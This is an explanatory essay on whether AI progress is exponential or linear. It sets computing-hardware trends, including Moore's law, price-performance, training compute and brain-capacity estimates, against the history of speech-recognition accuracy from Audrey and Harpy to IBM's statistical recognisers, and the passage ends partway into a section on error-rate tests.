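# Is AI progress exponential or linear? Computing hardware, speech recognition and other human-like tasks

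## What is the dispute about, and how are its quantities measured?

For roughly a century, the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money buys has grown exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor every few years. Many writers have inferred that machine intelligence must improve in the same way. Critics reply that machines have improved slowly, and at times hardly at all, at tasks that people find easy, and their main example is speech transcription. The two sides often fail to address each other's claims because one measures the inputs to AI systems while the other measures the systems' performance.

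### The argument from computing power

The best-known version of the inference from hardware to intelligence comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked for three decades on pattern recognition, including dictation software. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he proposed that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so the pace of technical change keeps rising. He thought forecasters miss this because any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the pace of the last few years will continue. He applied this argument to AI as follows.

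1. The speed of calculation that $1,000 buys has grown exponentially since about 1900, and the doubling time has itself shrunk, from three years to one.
2. A single technology, such as the flat silicon chip, eventually levels off, but a new one takes over each time and growth goes on.
3. The brain performs a finite amount of calculation. Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.
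4. Cheap computers will therefore match the brain's capacity at a date that anyone can read off the curve.
5. Engineers will also obtain the software of intelligence, most directly by scanning the brain and copying its design.
6. A machine with both will soon pass people, because machines can copy a learned skill to one another in seconds and their circuits run millions of times faster than neurons.

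He concludes that machine intelligence will reach and then surpass the human level, at a pace determined largely by the growth of computing power. According to the critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he still predicts a machine that can do whatever a person can in 2029, and the "Singularity", his word for change too fast for unaided people to follow, in 2045.

Kurzweil's evidence for hardware growth is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. His estimate of the brain's capacity is much rougher, but his argument barely depends on it, because with exponential growth even a large underestimate only modestly delays the date when computers match the brain. He calculated that the delay would be about nine years if the true capacity were a thousand times higher, and about 24 years if it were a billion times higher.

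Kurzweil backed his law with a small mathematical model, but the model does not support the software premise. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys and W the world's stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises over time and the result is a "double exponential". W covers only knowledge of how to design and build computing devices, and the model has no term for intelligence, so it can yield the first four premises at most.

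Kurzweil knew this, and called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He offered a table of dictation programs as evidence that software improves exponentially too. Between 1985 and 2000, their price fell from $5,000 to $50, their vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000, and the time users needed to train them fell from 180 minutes to 5. The table rates accuracy only as "Poor", "Fair" or "Good", which isn't enough to tell whether it grew exponentially, linearly or in some other way.

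### The complexity brake

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil recalled that after his 1999 book, critics told him that hardware might be growing exponentially but software was "stuck in the mud". Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves developed that objection in *Technology Review* in October 2011. In the passages that appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they point out that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics. It projects past rates into the future, and such projections "will work until they don't". They also argue that running today's software faster would not produce a mind. That would take smarter software, which they think requires a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers have barely begun to develop.

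Allen and Greaves also expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". In the central passage, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become, so each advance makes the next one harder. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a reconstruction of the essay by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, separates three routes to the software: a detailed science of the brain, a working duplicate of a brain, and a mind that engineers build from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They noted that brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as neuroplasticity.

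The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, put numbers on a similar idea. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (the square root of two, divided by two). That figure conflicts with his starting point, since the team has by assumption already built something more intelligent than itself. If the square law is calibrated to what the team achieved, the first machine's successor is 1.41 times as intelligent as the first machine, the next is 1.19 times as intelligent as its parent, and the series levels off at twice the intelligence of the first machine. If difficulty were only proportional to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last and growth would be exponential. The shape of the curve therefore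 depends on the exponent, which Naam assumed, and he allowed that difficulty might instead rise with the cube or exponentially.

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves within days. He wrote that most scientific laws describe the combined effect of many events that are individually unpredictable. Thermodynamics predicts the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a given molecule. In the same way, he argued, price-performance and capacity follow smooth paths even though single research projects are unpredictable. To the objection that trends hold only until they fail, he replied that engineers did stop shrinking vacuum tubes, but by then the pressure to find a replacement had grown, and computing power kept rising. To the claim that every structure in the brain is unique, he replied that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, by his estimate.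 That is far too little to specify 100 trillion connections separately, so the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times.

The gas analogy and the vacuum tube example both defend the hardware curve, which was less disputed. The genome argument does bear on software, but it limits only the length of the brain's blueprint, and a short blueprint can still be very hard to decipher. Kurzweil's strongest reply was a passing remark that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. If engineers can build capable software without a theory of cognition, slow progress in brain science need not hold them back. Speech recognition has since advanced in this way. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* credits its present state to deep neural networks, giant datasets and cloud servers. Allen and Greaves had considered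 the possibility of building a mind from scratch, but they expected the complexity brake to slow that work too.

AI Impacts found that the essay alone could not settle the dispute, because Allen and Greaves described progress in words, and the argument needed comparable measures of how far and how fast a field had moved. Dictation became the test case because people do it easily, engineers have worked on it since Bell Laboratories built its digit recogniser Audrey in 1952, and anyone can count the wrong words. Kurzweil had used dictation to illustrate his law, and in May 2010 Econlib (2010) cited against him the writer Robert Fortner's claim that its accuracy had stopped improving in 2001.

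### Five shapes of growth

Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". A quantity grows linearly if equal steps in the input add the same amount to it, and exponentially if they multiply it by the same factor. In a power law, doubling the input always multiplies the output by the same factor. In a log-linear relation, multiplying the input by a fixed factor, by convention ten, adds a fixed amount to the output. S-shaped growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling. In the table, x doubles from row to row to make the differences easy to see.

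| x | Linear: 10x | Exponential: 2^x | Power law: x² | Log-linear: 10 × log₂ x | S-shaped: 100 / (1 + e^(8 − x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 80 | 256 | 64 | 30 | 50 |
| 16 | 160 | 65,536 | 256 | 40 | 99.97 |

Early on, the exponential column is smaller than the linear one. It doubles with every unit of x, from start to finish. An exponential therefore has no "knee of the curve", the point after which Kurzweil writes that growth explodes. Where the curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. The S-shaped column multiplies by about 2.7 between x = 1 and x = 2, as an exponential with that factor would, so someone who saw only those two rows could not tell which curve they came from. Power laws can also fall. If an error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount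 of data, four times the data halves the error.

The log-linear column matters most for the dispute. If x is computing power and doubles every year, the output rises in a straight line, by 10 points a year. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), an early post on this possibility from the blog Crooked Timber, suggested that most problems might in the end resemble weather forecasting, where linear improvements require exponential growth in computation. The post presented this as a guess that still needed work.

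### Word error rate, benchmarks and training compute

The number attached to dictation is the word error rate (WER). A tester compares the machine's output with a reference transcript, a human-made text that the test treats as correct, and lines the two up so that they differ in as few places as possible. With S for the words that the machine substituted, D for those it deleted, I for those it inserted, and N for the number of words in the reference, the formula is

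WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take a reference of ten words and one possible output:

- Reference: please send the signed contract to our office by friday
- Output: please send the unsigned contract to office by next friday

The machine has substituted "unsigned" for "signed", deleted "our" and inserted "next". These three errors against a ten-word reference give a WER of 30%. Inserted words raise the error count without lengthening the reference, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%. WER counts all errors equally, even though omitting "our" is harmless here and "unsigned" changes which document arrives.

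A WER is hard to interpret without knowing which recordings were used, because a recogniser can do well on one kind of speech and badly on another in the same year. NIST's *Speech to Text*, a chart from the US standards institute that ran many of the field's tests, plots separate results for read, broadcast, conversational and other speech from 1988 to 2003, on an axis from 1% to 100%. To compare systems from different years, researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an agreed scoring rule. Most benchmark scores have a ceiling, such as 100% of questions answered correctly, so a score that climbs quickly must flatten near the top even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

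The usual measure of input to modern AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, whereas a machine's speed is measured in operations per second. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second delivers 10^21 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Training compute can therefore grow because chips become cheaper for their speed, developers buy more of them, or training runs last longer. Only the first of these is an improvement in hardware price-performance, which Kurzweil's curve plots.

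### Inputs, performance and usefulness

"Is AI progress exponential?" can mean three things. One is whether the inputs (operations per dollar, training compute, data and money) grow exponentially. Kurzweil's 49 machines and the falling prices in his dictation table are evidence about inputs. Even perfectly exponential growth in inputs would not establish what the extra computing achieves.

The question may instead concern measured performance, such as the word error rate (WER) on a given set of recordings or the score on a benchmark. The complexity brake would appear here as output that grows more slowly than input or stops growing. The answer can depend on the test and the scale, so anyone making a claim about performance has to name both.

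Usefulness is harder to measure, and it need not follow either of the others. Suppose a recogniser has a 10% chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others. About 35% of its ten-word sentences will contain no mistakes. At a 5% error rate the share is about 60%, and at 1% about 90%. For someone who must correct the text by hand, the move from 10% to 5% may decide whether dictation saves time, while a much larger improvement from a worse starting point may make no difference. Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* recalls a 2010 forecast by the journalist Matt Thompson, who expected automatic transcription to become "fast, free, and decent" in the near future. Cheaper computing directly helps make transcription fast and free, but whether a transcript is decent depends on its errors and on what the reader needs it for.

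The same gap can appear across a whole economy. According to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), information technology's share of investment had grown much larger after decades of exponential growth in computing power, but it was still the main driver of only a small part of the economy.

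## How fast has computing hardware improved?

Inputs are easier to measure than performance or usefulness, but people who say that hardware improves exponentially may mean any of four quantities. The first is the number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a chip, which is the subject of Moore's law. The second is the speed of a single processor, which determines how fast an ordinary program runs. The third is the price-performance that Kurzweil plotted, and the fourth is the training compute of AI models. All four have grown exponentially for long periods, but at very different rates.

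| Quantity | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years | 1971–2020 |
| Speed of a single processor | 1.7 years | About two decades, to the early 2000s |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 2.5 years | Since the early 2010s |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |

### Moore's law and the stall in clock speed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that a chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975, which required a doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore’s “Law” prevails for 50 years*, he reported in 1975 that the industry had managed it, and he lowered the future rate to a doubling every two years. TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* lists 2,300 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, and 54 billion on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip released in 2020. That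 is 24.5 doublings in 49 years, which matches Moore's revised rate. The pace was steady partly because chip companies treated his forecast as a target they had to meet to stay competitive.

For a long time, more transistors also meant a faster processor. The performance of a single processor grew by about 50% a year, partly because engineers kept raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles per second, and a good desktop chip of 2005 ran at 3.4 billion (3.4 GHz). But clock speeds had flattened sharply around the start of 2003, as the programmer Herb Sutter pointed out in the magazine Dr. Dobb's in 2005. On the earlier trend, desktop chips should already have been running at 10 GHz by then. Intel had delayed and then abandoned a 4 GHz chip.

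The main obstacle was heat. The power that a chip draws follows the formula

P = C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance that the transistors charge and discharge, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Until the early 2000s, engineers roughly followed a recipe that Robert Dennard of IBM had worked out in the 1970s. Suppose they shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then draws about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 = 0.48) and takes up half the area. A square millimetre of silicon therefore gets no hotter, although it now holds twice as many transistors and they switch faster.

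The recipe stopped working when voltage could no longer be reduced along with transistor size, because below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when switched off. If V stays constant, the same shrinkage leaves the power per transistor almost unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.98), so a square millimetre with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Processors had by then also reached about 100 watts, which Horowitz (2014) describes as the limit for cooling with a cheap heatsink and a fan quiet enough for an office. Manufacturers responded by lowering the frequency and using the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

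Moore's law itself has weakened more gradually. In a lecture, the computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) showed it slowing in Intel's processors and said that even unused transistors now cost money. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, about as many as doubling every two years from the A100 of 2020 would give. However, the B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each with about 104 billion transistors, slightly less than double the A100's count.

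### How parallel chips kept AI on the curve

Having many processors helps only if programmers can divide the work among them. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n processors, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With 1,000 processors, a program that is 95% parallel runs only about 20 times as fast as it would on one, because the remaining 5% still has to run one step at a time. A program that is 99.99% parallel runs about 900 times as fast. Most office software is closer to the first case. Neural networks, which underlie nearly all current AI, are much closer to the second, because training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a computer can calculate each entry of the result independently.

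Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw video games, perform thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor does one complicated calculation very quickly. Nvidia later added circuits specifically for multiplying tables of numbers. *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, by Microsoft's head of AI (Suleyman, 2026), gives speeds of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 of 2020, 989 trillion for the H100 of 2022 and 2,250 trillion for the B200 of 2024. Speed per chip doubled about every 17 months over those four years, although clock speeds had stalled long before. Researchers also used GPUs to train the speech recognisers of the 2010s.

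Some of these gains will not recur. Chip designers found that neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, and halving the number of digits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have gone from 32 binary digits per number to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, concludes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that there is little or no room to go further. Memory has also improved more slowly than processing power. By Suleyman's figures, the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory grew about fourfold while their processing power grew about eightfold, so peak speeds overstate what a chip delivers if it spends time waiting for data. In an interview with Zewe (*Q&A*, 2022), the MIT researcher Neil Thompson doubted that specialised chips could make up for the end of Moore's law in many fields, though AI has so far been an exception.

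### Is price-performance doubling every year or every two and a half?

Kurzweil's curve covers mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. His law implies that the doubling time has kept shrinking and is now under a year.

A 2023 forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, defends this view. It adds a recent graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, to Kurzweil's plot and concludes that the card fits the old trend. The card sold for $269.99 and performed 21.4 trillion operations per second. A curve through the whole plot gave a doubling time of 0.93 years. The post argues that estimates of two to three years come from looking only at GPUs, which are one technology with its own S-curve, and that forecasters who looked at only one technology in earlier decades would have been too pessimistic every time. It roughly estimates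 that computing would become about 10 times cheaper by 2030 under ordinary exponential growth and about 1,000 times cheaper under the accelerating curve.

The author acknowledged fitting the curve by eye. A former chip designer replied in the comments with a series of record-low prices for computing. Computing became 100 times cheaper between 1997 and 2003, another 100 times cheaper by 2012, and another 100 times cheaper by the time of the RX 7600. These intervals of 6, 9 and 11 years correspond to doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Price-performance therefore kept growing exponentially in this period, but the doubling time got longer, whereas Kurzweil's law predicts that it gets shorter.

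Later data are also evidence against the accelerating curve. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, after adjusting for inflation. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025, speed per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. A doubling time of 0.93 years would have produced nearly an eightfold gain. Epoch's fitted trend is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Speed per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Three years with only one such switch are a weak basis for estimating a long-run rate. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, Epoch finds a doubling about every 2.5 years.

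Estimates differ partly because they define operations and prices differently. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots 32-bit arithmetic and warns that this may understate gains for AI, which mostly uses shorter and faster number formats. The 2023 post listed 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second for one Nvidia card, and a commenter replied that its specialised circuits reach 661 trillion, eight times as many. For prices, Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made but Nvidia's at the sale price, which includes a large profit margin. On that basis, Google's best chip offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar. Any doubling time from roughly one and a half to two and a half years is defensible for the past decade, but the data do not support a current doubling time of under a year.

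### Why training compute grew much faster than chips improved

The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown several times faster than any measure of chip quality. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown 5x a year for leading language models since 2020 (90% interval: 4x to 6x), or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Across AI models since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year. Suleyman's claim of a trillionfold increase since 2010 depends on starting from a model that took 10^14 operations. Epoch AI's list for 2010 includes a model that took 5.4 × 10^16, and starting from that one makes the increase about 500 times smaller.

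Epoch AI has separated the growth since 2018 into its sources. For the models with the largest training runs, it fitted an exponential trend to each of three factors:

- The speed of each chip grew 1.41x a year.
- The number of chips grew 1.69x a year.
- The length of the training run grew 1.53x a year.

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, slightly less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because developers do not disclose all three figures for every model. Since the factors multiply, Epoch calculates each factor's share of the growth as the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Better chips account for just over a quarter of the growth, more chips for about two fifths, and longer runs for about a third. Over five years, better chips alone would have multiplied training compute by less than 6, while growth of 4.2x a year multiplied it by about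 1,300.

Most of the difference comes from spending more money on chips and on running them for longer. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year. If compute grows 5x a year, each dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much training compute as the year before, and higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of compute growth on a logarithmic scale.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result using data on about 500 AI supercomputers. It fits trends to those that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and were among the world's ten fastest at the time. Their performance grew 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months, while the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x. Power use grew 2.0x a year and hardware cost 1.9x. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3x a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), doubling every two and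 a half years, the same as Epoch's long-run figure for chips. About 70% of the growth in performance came from spending more. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers, but the fastest machines are hard to hide, and the estimate of performance growth has a narrow range of 2.4x to 2.7x a year.

The shift from government to company ownership of these machines helps explain where the money came from. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government computer with 27,648 AI chips that scientists used for many kinds of research. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and over 50 times Summit's performance. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which early commercial models attracted investment, which paid for larger machines, and those machines produced better models that attracted more investment. Kurzweil's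 curve does not reflect this cycle because it is drawn for a fixed amount of money.

### Has hardware matched the human brain?

Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by counting neurons and their connections. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a robot vision program needs to do the work of the retina, then scaled that up to the size of the whole brain to get about 10^14 instructions per second. Joe Carlsmith compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

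Much of the disagreement is about how often a connection between neurons performs a useful calculation. Kurzweil assumed 200 times a second. A commenter on the 2023 forum post argued for fewer than 10, which would bring Kurzweil's total down to about 10^15, in line with Carlsmith's central figure.

Based on Epoch's price data, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought an average of roughly 9 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second at the chips' theoretical peak.

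| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost in AI chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,100 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $230,000 |
| Carlsmith, high figure | 10^21 | $11 billion |

A single chip had passed Moravec's estimate by 2020 and Carlsmith's central figure by 2024. No single chip reaches Kurzweil's estimate at 16-bit precision, but nine B200s together do, and Summit had exceeded it more than a hundredfold by 2019. The largest data centre of late 2026 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, roughly 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, which is above Carlsmith's high figure.

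Matching the brain's speed turned out to be a poor guide to when particular abilities would arrive. None of the computers that passed these estimates had human abilities at the time. Summit spent its early years running scientific programs, because nobody had software that could make it think. The estimates also cover only the computation needed to run a mind, and a brain needs years of learning before it can do an adult's work. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. Developers used about 500 times that many to train Grok 4.

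### Limits on power, memory and money

The supply of chips is the most immediate limit. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that chip production had become a binding constraint because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI thinks the tightest point in late 2025 may have been high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. Only three companies make most of it. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply in 2025, so they have little left to gain by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI also notes that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

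Electricity is a harder limit at any single site. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected power to be the main constraint, though companies could spread a training run over several sites. Computation per watt has improved only about as fast as computation per dollar, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about as much demand for power as before. So far, construction has kept up. Epoch AI found that the record capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier data. A gigawatt-scale site now takes about two years to build.

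Longer training runs can't keep adding to the growth in training compute for long either. Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If they then stop lengthening their runs and change nothing else, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

Spending on AI computing is also becoming large relative to the companies that pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. AI developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply of chips because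 they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI expects that share to rise much higher within a few years, after which the developers' growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks speeding up production enough to maintain the current pace would require dramatic economic changes.

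## Why did dictation accuracy seem to stop improving before 2010?

Computing became about 100 times cheaper between 1997 and 2003. Over roughly the same years, the error rate of the best speech recognisers on recorded telephone calls fell only from around 40% to around 20%. In *Rest in Peas* (2010), the writer Robert Fortner concluded that the error rate had then stopped falling, far short of human accuracy, and that this undercut forecasts of artificial intelligence. The halt he described was partly real, but much of it came from changes in what researchers tested.

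### Pierce's attack and the ARPA programme

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, claimed long before Fortner's essay that a machine cannot take dictation without understanding language. He made the claim in a 1969 letter to the journal of the Acoustical Society of America. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which borrows the letter's title, summarises his argument. Pierce thought that people hear very little of what others say to them and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they are constantly guessing the words. A machine for general dictation would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

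Pierce accepted that machines could recognise about 95% of words if the vocabulary was small and the speakers few, but he saw no profitable use for that. He called the research a deception and a waste of money that had produced no solid knowledge. Bell Laboratories stopped its work on speech recognition. Furui recalls that it resumed only several years later, when a researcher named Itakura came from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

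ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (now DARPA), took the opposite view. From 1971 to 1976 it paid several universities and companies to build systems that could handle connected speech with fewer than 10% semantic errors, or mistakes about what a sentence means. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat that target with a semantic error rate of 5%. It handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words from men and women searching for documents. Its builder, Bruce Lowerre, stored the permitted sentences as paths through a network. According to his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, the program followed only a few of the best paths at a time.

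Harpy avoided Pierce's problem by restricting what people could say to it. Frederick Jelinek, who ran a rival group at IBM, was unimpressed. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he remarks that the project counted as a success because it "met its goals". He puts the perplexity of its grammar at only 2, meaning that the recogniser chose, on average, between the equivalent of two equally likely words at each point. His example sentences, about naval ships, match a test set from 1988, so he may have confused two grammars. Even if he did, any thousand-word system with a fixed list of permitted sentences had a much easier task than dictation.

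### How a classical recogniser chose its words

According to Jelinek, IBM started its own speech group in 1972 because it feared computers would become fast enough for every existing purpose and customers would have no reason to buy better ones. Speech recognition looked like a task that would use a lot of computing.

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels, and they treated speech as a garbled message. The speaker has a string of words W in mind and the recogniser receives a sound A. It has to find the string that most probably lies behind the sound. By Bayes' rule,

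P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so it makes no difference to the choice. The recogniser therefore picks the string with the largest value of

P(A given W) × P(W)

The acoustic model estimates the first factor, the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words, and the language model estimates the second, the probability that the speaker would say them. Recognisers of this type worked in four steps.

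1. The program cut the sound into slices of a hundredth of a second and labelled each slice with the closest of 200 standard sounds. Later systems used the acoustic measurements directly.
2. It calculated P(A given W) with a hidden Markov model. A pronunciation dictionary split each word into speech sounds, so "table" became T, EI, B and L. Each speech sound is a state in the model, or a short series of states. At every slice, the model either stays where it is or moves on, which allows for slow and fast speakers. Each state has its own probability of producing each standard sound. The model is "hidden" because the program observes only the slices and has to infer the states.
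3. It calculated P(W) with an n-gram language model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. IBM used trigrams, which look back two words. To estimate how likely "speech" is after "to recognize", the engineers took a large body of text and counted how often "speech" came next.
4. It searched for the best string. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10^37 sequences of ten words, far too many to score separately. The program used the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the recording slice by slice and keeps only the best path into each state. Programs could save more time by dropping paths that had fallen far behind, at the risk of losing the correct one.

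Fortner gives the well-known example that "recognize speech" can sound exactly like "wreck a nice beach". Suppose someone says "how to recognize speech" a little indistinctly, and the sound fits "how to wreck a nice beach" four times better. This table uses invented probabilities to show the calculation.

| | how to recognize speech | how to wreck a nice beach |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic fit (relative) | 1 | 4 |
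| Probability of each word after "how to" | recognize 1/1,000; speech 1/200 | wreck 1/100,000; a 1/5; nice 1/100; beach 1/500 |
| Language model (product of the row above) | 5 × 10^−6 | 4 × 10^−11 |
| Acoustic fit × language model | 5 × 10^−6 | 1.6 × 10^−10 |

The recogniser favours "recognize speech" by about 31,000 to 1, although it has no information about what either phrase means. If someone does say "how to wreck a nice beach", the sound has to favour those words by more than 125,000 to 1 before the program will write them down. Recognisers therefore tended to replace rare words with common ones that sounded similar. Fortner points out that the meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two rare words.

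### What faster computers and more text achieved

Around 1978, Jelinek's group switched from artificial grammars to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence. By 1984 its system, Tangora, could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary almost as fast as people read it aloud. But users had to pause after every word, and the engineers had to train the acoustic model separately for each user. Commercial products had similar restrictions in 1990. According to *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), from Bell Laboratories, they could recognise several thousand separately spoken words from a known speaker, or a small vocabulary such as digits from anyone on the telephone.

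Users no longer had to pause between words after 1997, when Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking and IBM released ViaVoice, which both accepted continuous speech. Dragon's founders, James and Janet Baker, had built one of the first recognisers based on hidden Markov models as students at Carnegie Mellon and had then worked in Jelinek's group. Both products needed faster computers. To recognise continuous speech, a program also has to work out where each word begins and ends, which greatly increases the number of paths to search, and it has to keep up with the speaker.

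Extra computing did much less for accuracy. In a 1998 test on broadcast news, the best system with no time limit had an error rate of 13.5%, while the best system limited to ten times the length of the recording had an error rate of 16.1% (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*). The unlimited system took about 2,000 times the length of the recording, so roughly 200 times as much processing time lowered the error rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Different teams built the two systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that faster chips alone would not have closed the gap with people.

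More text improved the language model, particularly by reducing the number of word sequences it had never seen. If a trigram never occurs in the training text, its estimated probability is zero, and the recogniser will get it wrong whenever someone says it. Jelinek's group dealt with this by mixing three estimates:

P(w₃ given w₁, w₂) = λ₃ × f(w₃ given w₁, w₂) + λ₂ × f(w₃ given w₂) + λ₁ × f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in the training text, and the three weights λ add up to 1. A word that has never followed a given pair of words still gets some probability from how often it follows the second word of the pair, or from how common it is overall.

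Developers had about a million words of text in the 1980s and more than 300 million by the mid-1990s. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006), Franz and Brants of Google described a collection of a trillion words. Even a trillion words can contain at most 0.4% of the roughly 2.7 × 10^14 three-word sequences (trigrams) that a 65,000-word vocabulary allows. Most of the missing ones are nonsense, but people constantly say sensible things that nobody has written down.

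The acoustic model needed recordings, which were scarcer than text. A speech sound changes with its neighbours, so IBM modelled each sound together with the one before and the one after. About 50 sounds give 50³, or 125,000, combinations. The engineers could not estimate them all, so they grouped similar ones together. In 2003 the speech researcher Roger Moore calculated how much more recorded speech the method would need to match people.

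Knowledge of grammar was the obvious alternative to more data, and Jelinek writes that his group was "sure" a grammatical model would beat trigrams. To build one, the group paid for a large collection of hand-parsed sentences. It also tried to predict words from the parts of speech of earlier words, but that didn't improve the language model. Trigrams remained hard to beat, even though everyone involved thought they were crude.

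### Error rates on different kinds of speech

NIST ran shared tests of speech recognition from the late 1980s. The lowest error rates depended heavily on the kind of speech. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected the lowest rates for read speech and telephone calls up to 1996. The last telephone figure comes from Fortner.

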